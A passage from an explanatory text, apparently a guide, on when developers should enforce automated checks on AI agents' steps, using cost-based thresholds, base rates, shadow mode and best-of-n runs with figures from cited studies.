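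Provost and Fawcett use the same idea to compare many checks at once. They plot every setting of every check on one ROC graph and draw the convex hull, the line a rubber band would make if stretched around the upper left of the points. Only settings on the hull can have the lowest expected cost for some combination of costs and base rate, so a developer can discard the others and switch between the remaining ones as conditions change. Drummond and Holte (2005) also discuss judging a classifier by its expected cost over a range of possible costs instead of a single guess.

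### Different thresholds for different tasks

The break-even can also vary from item to item. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. These figures imply that the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment above 15% and a $1,000 payment above 4%. A refund desk could similarly vary its threshold with the amount.

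The right decision can also depend on the base rate. In the earlier example based on Advani's three kinds of customer service, the same check had a precision of about 65% for airline and retail tasks and 6% for telecom. With a break-even of 9.1%, the developer should enforce the check for airline and retail but not for telecom, where it would repair about 6 runs and spoil about 10. A developer who looked only at the pooled precision of 52% would have enforced it everywhere.

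The rates r and d can also differ between tasks. Reitich measured how often one model's worked solution helped or misled another on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity. When the test set mixed the levels equally, a single pair of rates predicted the resulting accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points. When the test set contained only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points, but using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8.

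Finding useful groups in real data is harder. Reitich tried six features of school mathematics problems to see where having a second model choose between two answers would help. The best feature was the number of sentences: the procedure seemed to help on problems with up to five sentences and hurt on longer ones. However, the group with the longest problems had only 134 of them, and Reitich chose the feature after looking at all six, so the pattern may be due to chance. Splitting tasks by stakes or by known differences in the agent's work is safer than searching the log for a split that looks good.

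### When not to enforce a check

A developer should compare a check with two simpler policies, never acting and always acting. Zhang did this for classifiers that use a model's first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the classifier. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every time raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the saved records don't show, for every model, that the classifier was tuned without the test data.

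Rejecting an item isn't worthwhile, even if the item is certainly wrong, when handling the rejection costs at least as much as it can save (c ≥ r × M). This may be true of a typing mistake in an internal note. When a rejection can save more than it costs, the developer should still not enforce the check if even the items it rates most suspicious are wrong less often than the break-even rate.

The developer can either switch such checks off or run them in shadow mode. Logging makes sense if somebody will use the log, for example to improve the check. With automatic retries in the running example, enforcement loses about two tasks per 10,000 steps. If the developer raised the specificity from 0.90 to 0.99, the check would still repair about 47 wrong steps but spoil only 5 correct ones, a gain of about 42. To get there, the developer needs labelled false alarms from the log. If nobody will label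 them, a model judge in shadow mode uses a model call per step without changing anything.

The developer can also choose something between logging and full enforcement, such as sending alarms to a person instead of back to the agent, or blocking only actions that are hard to reverse. Vasudev and colleagues suggest letting the agent take its first two steps without interference, which they report recovers 2 to 3 points. But on ALFWorld, undoing only later actions gave Qwen a success rate of 4.3%, below the 5.8% it reached with no critic.

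They also suggest running the task several times and choosing the best result, because this doesn't disturb a run in progress. Always choosing the better of two runs would have raised the three agents' scores on HotPotQA by 7 to 11 points. But a developer would need a reliable way to choose, and when two of Qwen's runs disagreed, the critic picked the right one in only two of eight cases. The extra runs must also have no side effects, so an agent that pays refunds would have to make its attempts in an isolated copy of the system and carry out only the chosen one.
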